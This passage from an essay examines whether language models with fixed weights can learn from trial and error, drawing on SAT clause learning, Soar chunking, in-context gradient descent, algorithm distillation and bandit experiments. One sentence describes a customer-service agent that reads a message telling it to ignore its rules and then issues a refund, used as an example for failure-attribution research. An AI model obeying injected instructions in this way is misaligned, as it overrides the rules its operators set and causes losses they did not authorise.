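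Haken's theorem also doesn't apply to people or neural networks, because neither is restricted to resolution. Both people and language models have learned a good deal about counting before they see the pigeonhole problem. A language model can also write a definition into its context and use it in later steps. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for a system that can do that.

The theorems about clause learning don't support the claim that learning has to change the solver itself, either. The program that runs the search stays the same. Only its list of clauses changes, and it treats the learned clauses exactly like the original ones. This is closer to a fixed-weight model reading its own notes than to a model whose weights change. Notes are enough because a SAT solver can express everything it learns as a clause. The theory has no equivalent of the hunches and implicit knowledge that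 Lee thinks cannot go into notes.

### Soar and the price of remembering

Clause learning grew out of earlier AI research on explanation-based learning, in which a program works out why something happened and stores the explanation for later. Soar, a general problem solver from the early 1980s, used the same approach. Its designers wanted one system that could handle many kinds of task, from puzzles to configuring computers. They added a learning mechanism called chunking, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) explain in *Chunking in Soar*.

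Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. At each step, all the rules that fit the current situation suggest what to do next. If they don't settle the matter, for example because three moves are possible and no rule ranks one above the others, Soar has reached an impasse. It makes resolving the impasse a new goal and searches for an answer, perhaps by trying out the moves internally. That search can lead to further impasses, which Soar handles in the same way. Once it has resolved an impasse, it creates a new rule, called a chunk. The "if" part contains the features of the original situation that the search used, and the "then" part contains the answer. In a similar situation later, the rule supplies the answer and the impasse doesn't arise.

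Laird and colleagues demonstrated this on the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. Soar used chunks from earlier parts of a search to shorten later parts of the same search, so it learned during a problem and not only between problems. The chunks also transferred to new situations. For example, a search for a way to get the empty cell into the middle doesn't use the number on the tile being moved, so the resulting rule doesn't include that number. The rule can also apply when the board is rotated. Sixty-one chunks were enough to place the tiles one after another from any solvable starting position. Without transfer, Soar would have needed 170.

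Some of the move sequences required deeper searches than the program could manage in a reasonable time, so a person told it which moves to try first, and it checked that they worked. On a three-disk Tower of Hanoi, it learned eight chunks from a single solution, and these covered every case of the method it used. The same chunks also solved the two-disk version.

How far a chunk transfers depends on how the programmer describes the problem. Suppose the program stores the board as a list of tile positions, ordered by tile number. It can't look up a position without using the tile's number, so the number ends up in every rule, and a rule learned with tile 3 won't apply to tile 5. Soar could not yet learn new representations in 1985, as its designers acknowledged. Like clause learning on the pigeonhole formulas, it could learn only in the terms it had been given.

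Chunking could also make Soar slower, as Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. They measured eight tasks before and after learning. After learning, Soar needed far fewer actions on all eight, but on four it took at least as long as before. The table shows five of the tasks. An overall speed-up below 1 means Soar became slower.

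| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 times | 10.27 |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.13 times | 5.22 |
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 6.53 times | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.21 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59 times | 0.25 |

Five chunks, or learned rules, made Soar four times slower on the magic square. Five is too few for the number of rules to explain the slowdown, and Tambe and colleagues traced it to the time needed to check individual rules. For example, a rule might apply if a path of ten steps connects two points. If three connections lead onwards from every point, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths to consider, and Soar may have to go through many of them to find out whether the rule applies. The team found such slow chunks in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had tried in Soar, but nobody could guarantee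 that learning wouldn't slow the system down on the next task.

SAT solvers face a similar trade-off. GRASP, an early learning solver, could record several clauses after one failure. This usually reduced the number of guesses it needed, but the extra learning and propagation could make it slower overall. Solvers therefore have to discard some of what they learn, which is the subject of *Too much information: why CDCL solvers need to forget learned clauses* (2022).

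Tambe and colleagues limited what a rule could express so that the work of checking a chunk would grow at most in proportion to its length. Programmers then had to describe their tasks in a less expressive language, whereas the short proof of the pigeonhole problem depended on a more expressive one.

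## What would a machine substitute have to do?

A SAT solver stores what it learns as clauses, and Soar stores it as rules. A language model could store what it learns in several places, and people who disagree about whether it can learn while it works often have different places in mind.

### Four places to keep experience

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a notation that makes the options easy to compare. A model with weights θ receives a problem description d. It may also receive s, an earlier candidate solution to start from, and c, notes on earlier attempts. It writes an attempt, and a program turns the attempt into a new candidate and scores it. Together, d, s and c make up the context. In slightly simplified form, with a subscript i on anything that can change from one attempt to the next, experience can go

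- nowhere: P(attempt | d, θ)
- into the candidate solution: P(attempt | d, sᵢ, θ)
- into notes as well: P(attempt | d, sᵢ, cᵢ, θ)
- into the weights as well: P(attempt | d, sᵢ, cᵢ, θᵢ)

Suppose someone wants a program that finds exact duplicates among 20,000 photos on an old external disk. Faster programs score higher, provided they find every duplicate in a test folder.

If the model keeps nothing from earlier attempts, it writes, say, 100 programs independently, and the user keeps the fastest, a method called best-of-N. The obvious program compares every photo with every other one, about 200 million pairs, and the model may write it thirty times because no attempt affects the next.

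With state reuse, the model starts from a program that an earlier attempt produced and tries to improve it. For example, that program might compare only photos with the same file size, since exact copies always have the same size. The software that picks the starting program favours high scorers but sometimes picks a poor one, which keeps the search from settling on one approach too early. However, a program doesn't show what else the model tried. If reading eight photos at once turned out to be slower, the model may well try it again in a later attempt.

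A note can prevent that: "Reading in parallel is slower because the disk is the bottleneck." The next attempt can then read less, for example by comparing the first few kilobytes of photos of the same size and reading the rest only if those match.

Finally, a training program can shift θ so that the model is more likely to write code like the faster programs. After enough training, the model would tend to write programs that read little from the disk even when s and c are empty. An experimenter can find out where a system keeps what it has learned by deleting the candidates, deleting the notes or restoring the original weights, and seeing which of these removes the improvement.

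Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a fixed-weight model to a student who keeps trying a hard programming assignment but "can never internalize the new ideas" behind it. The comparison fits best-of-N well, but when applied to a student with good notes, it assumes that notes are not enough, which is disputed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, defines learning more neutrally, covering changes to both the model's weights and what its harness stores. The harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do.

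### Six requirements

Storing lessons helps only if they are worth keeping. A machine substitute for human trial and error would therefore have to choose attempts that teach it something, get feedback on them, and work out which part of an attempt caused the result. It would also have to form new concepts as well as record facts, build later learning on earlier learning, and do all this in a practical number of attempts.

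An attempt is informative if its result is likely to rule out a lot. A common measure is expected information gain,

EIG(x) = H(beliefs now) − expected H(beliefs after seeing the result of x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the disk and the processor are equally likely to be what slows the photo program down, H is 1 bit. Timing a program that reads every photo but compares nothing would settle the matter, so it has an expected gain of 1 bit. A solver meets this requirement if its attempts reduce its uncertainty faster than randomly chosen ones, without making it confident of something false.

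Current models seem to have room to improve at choosing experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), biology experiments chosen by this formula yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those the best frontier model chose when prompted, although the two tied on one dataset. People don't choose perfectly either. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models them as choosing the most informative experiment from a limited set of candidates, and giving that model more computing power eventually makes it describe people less accurately.

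For the photo program, a timer and a list of the known duplicates can serve as a checker, a procedure that scores an attempt or determines whether it is correct. A new theory has no such checker. Byrnes points out that people did mathematics long before proof assistants, the programs that verify proofs mechanically. One substitute is to ask the model itself. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has a model answer a question, asks the same model whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability it gives to "True" as a confidence score. To test whether such a signal can replace a checker, researchers could hide the checker from the model, let it work from its own judgments, and use the checker to score the attempts afterwards. If only the model's own ratings rose, it would have become more lenient without producing better attempts.

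It can be hard to tell how much even good feedback helps. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents that failed an assignment could get a diagnosis and submit once more. This raised the share of assignments they completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, but some of that gain may come from the second try rather than the diagnosis.

Knowing that an attempt failed is also different from knowing why. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules, decides to grant a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision. To find the cause, Shah's method keeps everything before a given step, has the model redo that step, and runs the agent forward many times to see how often the outcome changes. Redoing an early, irrelevant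 step also sometimes changes the outcome, because the agent then makes its later decisions again. Shah therefore blames the last step where a redo reliably changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a small artificial example with a known cause.

A solver would meet the requirement if it could name that step without all the reruns. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each found it in 50.8% of transcripts averaging nine steps. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, they scored 35.7% and 25.0%. All the scores on the longer transcripts are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a very small test set, so the gap between these two models may mean little.

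In the same study, a small open model called Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short transcripts, however the researchers prompted it. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found the step in 48%. Part of that advantage came from training the classifier on labelled examples. Still, a model may hold useful information about its own failures that never reaches its notes.

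New concepts are harder to test for than new facts. "The disk is the bottleneck" is a fact that anyone who knows about disks can use, whereas Cook's redefined pigeons, which made a short proof possible, are closer to a concept. Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking questions that the books don't answer directly. Success would show that the model could acquire a whole set of connected concepts without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts failure, but says nobody has done the experiment. The experiment would also test only whether the model can learn concepts that someone else invented, which should be easier than inventing them.

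For learning that builds on earlier learning, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts and therefore learns the next one faster. The essay considers this the weakest point of current language models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures it as forward transfer. With K tasks in a fixed order,

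FWT = average over k = 2, …, K of (accuracy on task k after learning tasks 1 to k − 1, minus the original model's accuracy on task k).

If the original model scores 40% on a task and 55% after learning only the earlier tasks, the gain on that task is 15 points. A positive average gain means earlier learning helps with tasks the model has not yet practised.

Even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret without such a comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* arranges its assignments in ladders of five. Later assignments draw on experience from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders, with its weights fixed throughout. These figures combine what it learned during the test with what it could do from the start. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating learning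 from initial ability by running the same agent once with its accumulated memory and once with its memory reset.

How many attempts a learner can make depends on the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave their model 25,600 attempts per problem, which cost around $500, or about two cents per attempt. If each attempt were a week-long laboratory experiment, running that many one after another would take almost 500 years. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave best-of-N the same number of attempts, which is the right comparison because a learner that can't beat best-of-N with equal attempts has gained nothing from learning.

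### Byrnes's three marks and the sealed data centre

Byrnes uses the term "real" continual learning for learning that continues and accumulates over a lifetime of use. His main examples are the human brain and programs that taught themselves Atari games or board games. In March 2026 he listed three features that these learners share. First, they gain knowledge and not just information, so they can develop new ways of understanding a situation as well as keep track of it. Second, their capacity to learn is huge and open-ended, so they can go from knowing nothing to being experts as new learning builds on old. Third, they find out things nobody has shown them, as an Atari program does when it improves without ever seeing an expert play.

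These marks overlap with the requirements above but set no limit on the number of attempts. To show what learning can do, Byrnes points to how much AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, changes over a million games. Such a program can have all three marks and still learn far too slowly to solve a single olympiad problem in an afternoon.

Byrnes also offers a thought experiment based on "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase for future AI that he discusses in connection with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He imagines a data centre containing actual geniuses, sealed off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years with a virtual reality to live in. Byrnes expects that whoever opened it would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think fixed-weight language models could do this, however long their contexts.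 He allows that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute, since people can't learn much in that time. Nobody can run the experiment, so it gives no evidence either way, but it describes what success would look like.

One reader objected that this requirement is arbitrarily strict. If an agent stores a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when needed, it has learned something with its weights fixed. If it kept recording and using new facts indefinitely, it might collect the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet, and the reader asked why that wouldn't be real learning.

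In reply, Byrnes imagined Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who gets a database with the knowledge of a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a safety rule for pulsed lasers and doesn't know what "laser" or "pulsed" means. He would need years of study before he could use the database. The reader answered that textbooks explain how facts connect, and that language models, unlike Grog, already understand a great deal. Byrnes replied that language models would be in Grog's position with a science nobody has invented yet, and so would a person from today who woke up in 2100.

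The Grog example shows that a record is useless to someone who lacks the concepts to read it. But a reader with most of the concepts might still get the rest from a good explanation, and few new ideas are as far from existing knowledge as lasers were from the Stone Age. By the broad definition of learning used so far, the agent that remembers a favourite colour has learned, but it has only recorded a fact, which is the easiest part of what a substitute would have to do.

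### Copying the process or matching the results

The claim that a fixed-weight model cannot replicate human trial and error may mean that it cannot work the way people do, or that it cannot solve the problems people solve. Researchers would test the first by comparing how the machine's attempts and people's attempts change after each failure, as Allen and colleagues did with their tool-placing program. To test the second, they only need to see which problems the machine solves and what resources it uses.

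A machine can match a person's results without learning as it works, because it may already know what the person would have to find out. Byrnes himself gives the example of programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A person would learn while doing them, he says, but someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

Cheap attempts can also make up for a lack of learning. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then N attempts succeed at least once with probability

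1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a more than 99% chance of solving it within 5,000 attempts, as long as a checker can recognise the success. According to Lee, Newman guessed that AlphaProof tried millions or perhaps billions of paths on its olympiad problems. Lee adds that AlphaProof also had its own way of learning about a problem as it worked.

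Someone who wants only a result, such as a faster program or a better mathematical bound, needs one good solution and can throw away the model that found it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* likewise warns that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model might reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently.

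Byrnes's sealed data centre also tests results, but over a century instead of an afternoon. Knowledge from before the centre was sealed would help less and less as the new sciences moved away from it, and no checker exists for a new school of philosophy. A machine could therefore match people on every olympiad problem and still fail Byrnes's test.

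## Can a model with fixed weights learn as it works?

Fixed weights can carry out a learning rule on whatever is in the context. Researchers have shown exactly how for one simple case, in a calculation of a few lines. This counts against Byrnes's reason for expecting fixed-weight models to fail his test, which is that real learning requires changing the weights.

### One step of learning inside an attention layer

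Suppose a model sees two examples, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and has to predict the output for 3. The rule is doubling, so the answer is 6.

A training program could fit a tiny model that has a single weight w and predicts w × input. It starts with w = 0 and measures how wrong the model is on the two examples:

error = ½(2 − w × 1)² + ½(4 − w × 2)².

It then moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This method is gradient descent, and developers use versions of it to train almost all neural networks. Each example pushes w by (correct output − predicted output) × input. At w = 0 both predictions are 0, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step gives

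w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0.

The model now predicts 1.0 × 3 = 3.0 for the new input, which is halfway to the correct answer.

A transformer's attention layers let each token draw on other tokens in the context. As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), such a layer can reach the same prediction with its own weights fixed. It compares the new token with each example to get a score, multiplies the score by something it reads from the example, and adds up the results. The researchers chose the layer's weights so that the score is the example's input times the new input, and the thing it reads is the example's output. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the layer computes

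0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.0.

The results agree because the two calculations multiply the same numbers in different orders. Gradient descent adds up output × input over the examples and then multiplies by 3, while the attention layer multiplies each input by 3 first. The 0.1 is part of the layer's fixed weights, and nothing in the network stores w = 1.0.

More layers can take more steps. A second step would bring w to 1.5 and a third to 1.75, for predictions of 4.5 and 5.25. A step size of 0.2 would have given exactly 6 in one step, but the same step size would overshoot with larger inputs. Training therefore has to find a step size that works well on average over the problems it covers.

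This construction leaves out softmax, an operation in standard attention that turns the scores into shares adding up to 1. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They trained a single layer of this kind on random linear problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions closely matched those of one gradient step, and its weights, after rescaling, matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain this match by proving that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step on such problems. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks with several layers, which beat plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it.

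### What language models do with examples

Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only small transformers and simple problems. Language models aren't trained on neat lists of inputs and outputs, so they might learn from examples in some other way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for signs of gradient descent in real language models, mainly LLaMA-7B, and found several reasons to doubt that these models learn from examples this way.

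In a model of LLaMA's size, the hand-built construction would need two of the layer's weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros. The real matrices are far less sparse. If we swap the two examples above, gradient descent still gives 3.0, because it adds up their contributions. But LLaMA's answers on a news-classification task changed when Shen and colleagues showed it the same eight examples in different orders. They also found that examples in the context and actual gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

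The order test rules out only methods that ignore the order of examples. It doesn't rule out a learner that takes a gradient step after each example, because that learner's results would also depend on order. Still, nobody has shown that language models learn from their context by gradient descent, and experiments with small models show only that a transformer can learn this way.

According to *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, for a simplified transformer block, adding context has the same effect as leaving it out and making a very simple change to the block's weights. The first of these papers extends the result to more realistic blocks, but leaves analysing models trained on language to future work. The equivalence shows that context can do some of what a weight change does, but not that the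 model has learned anything good, because one can always redescribe a change of input as a change of weights, whether or not it was useful. For example, if a network multiplies a number by 2 and the context changes that number from 3 to 5, the result is 10. A weight of 3⅓ applied to the original 3 would also give 10.

### Why Byrnes thinks imitation isn't enough

Byrnes cites von Oswald's result as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, but his argument is about what happens over millions of updates.

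He imagines a transformer trained on the full record of another neural network learning the Atari game Breakout. The other network, a deep Q network, starts out playing at random and improves by reinforcement learning over a million steps. The transformer learns to predict each move. Then someone freezes its weights and has it play whichever move it predicts is most likely to come next. To keep imitating the deep Q network, it would have to improve as that network did. But the deep Q network improved because a program kept changing its weights, and the frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context.

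Byrnes agrees that a perfect imitator could reproduce the deep Q network's learning. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power, considers every possible computer program as an explanation for its data. One of those programs is the deep Q network together with its rule for updating weights, so with enough data the method would settle on that program and could run it forward. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, which contains only what some setting of its weights can compute in a forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. Training ends up with the forward pass that comes closest to the learner, but Byrnes thinks even that one will be a poor match. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which is no longer imitation.

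Byrnes makes the same point about imitating people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the learning process in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field that isn't in the training data.

Models can write out long chains of reasoning, which gives them many forward passes, but Byrnes says that even 10,000 passes would change nothing in his argument. That is too strong as a claim about what is possible, but he has a point in practice. Results from a transformer's last layers reach the first layers of the next pass only through the token it has just written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries about 17 bits, roughly enough to record one weight, so writing out a network with a million weights would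 take about a million tokens. The learner in the example changes its weights a million times, and writing them all out after each change would take about a trillion tokens.

However, a model can copy a learner's behaviour without copying its weights. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested a middle position, in which learning from context works well for ideas close to what the model already knows and gradually fails for more distant ones. Byrnes replied that a really new field is far too distant for this to work. Experiments could measure where the failure begins.

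### Learning to learn from someone else's mistakes

DeepMind researchers had already tried a small version of Byrnes's experiment in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on thousands of separate tasks and saved everything each learner did, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict a learner's next action from a stretch of this history long enough to cover several attempts. Because the learner keeps getting better, the transformer can predict well only if it accounts for the improvement. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with only its own attempts as context.

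In one task, Dark Room, the player searches a nine-by-nine grid for a goal it can't see. It knows its own position and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. After 20 steps it starts again from the centre, with the goal in the same place. The frozen transformer got better from one attempt to the next. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to explore. In a harder version, the player has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows 6,561 combinations. The frozen transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training but did almost as well as possible when tested on mostly new ones. It also needed less experience than the algorithms it had learned from, although they did slightly better in the end.

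This is trial-and-error learning with fixed weights, so imitation can produce it. But the transformer had very little to learn in each task. Finding one of 81 squares takes about 6.3 bits of information, and finding the key and the door takes about 12.7. Everything else stayed the same from task to task, so the transformer could have learned in training how to search a dark room and then only had to remember where the goal was. A deep Q network that starts with random weights also has to learn how to play.

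Laskin and colleagues also tested the method on a slot-machine problem with ten levers. The rewards were nearly always on odd-numbered levers during training and on even-numbered ones in the test. The frozen transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it had learned more than where rewards usually are, but it hadn't needed a new way of searching.

The method needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts. That is easy when an attempt lasts 20 or 50 steps, but the team named longer tasks as the method's main limitation. Four years later, *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still describes the need for a long history as a bottleneck. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting the data can mean training thousands of learners, and that the ability to learn from context can fade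 as training continues. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that the transformer also tends to copy the flaws of the algorithm it was trained to imitate. It proposes that the transformer also learn how its surroundings respond and use that to plan.

Byrnes has read three papers in this line of research and thinks the idea doesn't really work. That judgment seems too harsh for the small tasks. But algorithm distillation is no evidence that imitation would be practical in his own example, which involves a million steps and a skill learned from scratch.

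### Models that don't only imitate

When a reader pointed out that developers also use reinforcement learning, Byrnes conceded that his essay had moved a bit sloppily between related claims. He still thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation, but he also makes the broader claim that no form of training can teach a model with frozen weights to imitate open-ended learning.

Reinforcement learning answers the narrower argument, because it can reward a model for testing a guess and changing course when the guess fails, with no demonstrator to copy. Laskin and colleagues compared their transformer with RL², a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adapt quickly with its weights fixed. RL² learned the grid tasks just as well and did somewhat better on a three-dimensional maze, but it did worse on the slot-machine problem when the rewards moved to the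 even-numbered levers. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a fixed-weight model that learns, but what the model learned in training may also limit which options it tries.

The broader claim still holds despite this reply. Reinforcement learning changes which weights the developers freeze, but the model must still do all its later learning in its activations and context. Whether that is enough for a long project depends on how much the model can do with its context.

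In principle, a model with fixed weights can do anything a computer can. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory that it could read and write. With the right prompts and no change to its weights, the model could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program given unlimited memory and time. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proved that a language model doesn't need the separate memory if it can write a chain of reasoning of unlimited length.

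With unlimited writing, a transformer can compute as wide a range of things as Solomonoff induction can, including a deep Q network with its updating rule. The simulated network's weights would change in memory while the language model's own weights stayed the same. So this kind of learning is possible with fixed weights, and long chains of reasoning can expand what a model can compute.

These proofs don't show whether it would be practical. Training a network with a million weights for a million steps takes at least a trillion multiplications. A language model that did one multiplication per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need more than 300 years, and a Turing machine needs many steps for each multiplication. Someone also has to supply the program, because the proofs show only that a model could follow a good learning algorithm written into its context, not that it would come up with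 one.

Schuurmans also notes that a model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, if it always gives the same output for the same text and can read only a bounded amount of it. This limit matters little in practice. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, and a million-token context has far more possible states than any task could use.

A language model that can run programs avoids the 300 years. A coding agent asked to get good at Breakout could write a deep Q-learning program and run it. The learning algorithm would then run at full speed, but it would change the weights of a separate network, not those of the language model. Byrnes accepts that a setup which collects data and trains on it in a loop might work. He says this isn't a counterexample to his argument, because the learning would come from the training code and not from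 imitation.

That defends Byrnes's argument only as a claim about the fixed-weight model itself. Together with the networks it trains, the model could learn Breakout with a practical amount of resources, so the argument is no reason to expect the whole system to fail at the game. The same approach would be less useful for developing a new theory, which has no score to train on. Even in Breakout, the language model could get a move from the network but might understand no better than before why the move was good. An agent that trained a copy of itself, or used a method such as Doc-to-LoRA to turn documents directly into weight changes, would no longer be a fixed-weight model.

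### Would a longer context be enough?

Dario Amodei is more optimistic than Byrnes about what models can do without a breakthrough. In August 2025 he said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed whether continual learning is necessary at all. Byrnes disagrees with Amodei. He thinks Amodei is suggesting longer contexts, and that Amodei considers it at least possible that these alone would be enough for a data centre full of geniuses.

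Several companies offer models with contexts of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, far more than Newman wrote on his yellow pad. But a model that writes 100 tokens a second would fill that context in about five and a half hours, and a team of geniuses working for years would need vastly more.

Byrnes objects that no context could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5. That is surely right, but Amodei's suggestion is about models that already know a great deal, which might need much less from their context than GPT-2 would. He does assume that a model makes good use of a long record of its own attempts, and researchers have tested that on much shorter records.

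### When to try something new

Many of these tests use a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. The player chooses repeatedly between several buttons that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. To do well, it has to exploit the button that looks best while still exploring the others. A player that never explores may be unlucky with the best button at the start and never press it again. Standard algorithms such as UCB ("upper confidence bound") avoid this by adding a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons tried less often.

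Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The main version had five buttons, one that paid out 60% of the time and four that paid out 40% of the time. With a basic prompt that listed every earlier result, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of runs. Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and gave each button's average instead of the list of results. Without the averages, the same prompt failed. In these tests, GPT-4 explored well only when someone else had summarized its results, which is easy for five buttons and much harder for a mathematical proof.

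Those models are now very old, and *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews later findings. Nie and colleagues (2025) reported that extra training, or help from a standard algorithm, improves exploration. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason before answering behave more like people on simple bandit problems but still struggle to explore deliberately in more complex settings. Pan and colleagues reported that most language models did worse than people in open-ended tasks, partly because they decided too early.

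By 2026, some models could handle the simplest version well unless the options had misleading labels. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave each model three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points and showed it the average reward it had got from each. In some runs the labels were random strings. In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either on the right options or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret, which is 0 for a player that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst.

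| Player | Random labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards in these runs had no randomness, so trying each option once would have shown which was best. Qwen and OLMo instead kept choosing the option with the promising name. A model that hasn't yet received 75 points has little reason to treat 25 as a poor reward, and the models did explore much more when the rewards were negative. Gemini was much harder to mislead, so the problem doesn't affect all fixed-weight models equally, although with only ten runs per condition the smaller differences may be due to chance.

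Scientific experiments are a closer match for hard problem solving. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on seven sets of real experimental results, including protein variants and chemical reactions. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and received the results. For one protein, it could test 100 of about 160,000 possible variants. The researchers compared the models with statistical methods other scientists had published for these kinds of data.

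The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no model beat it on average. To find out why, Akke and colleagues checked whether the models stuck to their prior assumptions about chemistry. Instead, the models revised those assumptions more than the evidence justified, especially after the first results.

The models also stayed close to experiments they had already seen, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". The models mentioned exploring in their written reasoning in 92% of cases, but how much they said they wanted to explore had little or no connection with how new their choices were. Letting them reason before they chose made them stay even closer, and telling them to explore didn't help. Context-stickiness may explain why Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that some open models chose experiments no worse when the results they saw had been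 shuffled. Shuffling leaves the same experiments in the context, so a model that stays close to them will make similar choices.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models a tool that fitted a statistical model to the data and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. This is a simple case of a fixed-weight model using a program that learns. The models explored more with the tool. When the researchers also removed the list of past experiments from the context, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool, the models explored about as much as a standard statistical method.

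This is some evidence against the idea that more context is enough, since a model explored better with less. But exploring more didn't reliably improve results. The tool gave no dependable improvement, and removing the history helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Seven datasets are too few to show when each is better, and newer models may behave differently. Context length was not the problem, because no run had more than 100 experiments in its history.

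## Do current models learn an unfamiliar game while playing it?

By September 2026, a language model could work out unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than a typical person, as long as the software running the model kept its earlier reasoning. Just over a year earlier, people were still clearly better at learning from repeated play.

### Twenty Questions in 2025

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, June 2025) compared people and language models at Twenty Questions. The secret word came from a fixed list of 157, and the player had up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. A good question rules out about half the remaining words, so a perfect player needs at most eight questions to narrow the list to one. Because the list never changes, a player can improve from round to round by finding better ways to divide it.

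Each model played five rounds, wrote a short strategy based on them, and then played new rounds with the strategy in its context. In a pilot, the short strategy worked better than the full record of the earlier rounds. The strategies raised the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by 4% to 6%. But when the models kept revising their strategies over 50 rounds, Claude's advantage over a version without experience shrank, GPT-4o gained little, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after the fifth round.

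Eight university students played 20 rounds each. All of them averaged a higher score than Claude, the best of the models, and some came close to perfect questioning. The average includes their first rounds, so it reflects both how well they started and how fast they learned. But Wang and colleagues report that people improved noticeably after a single game.

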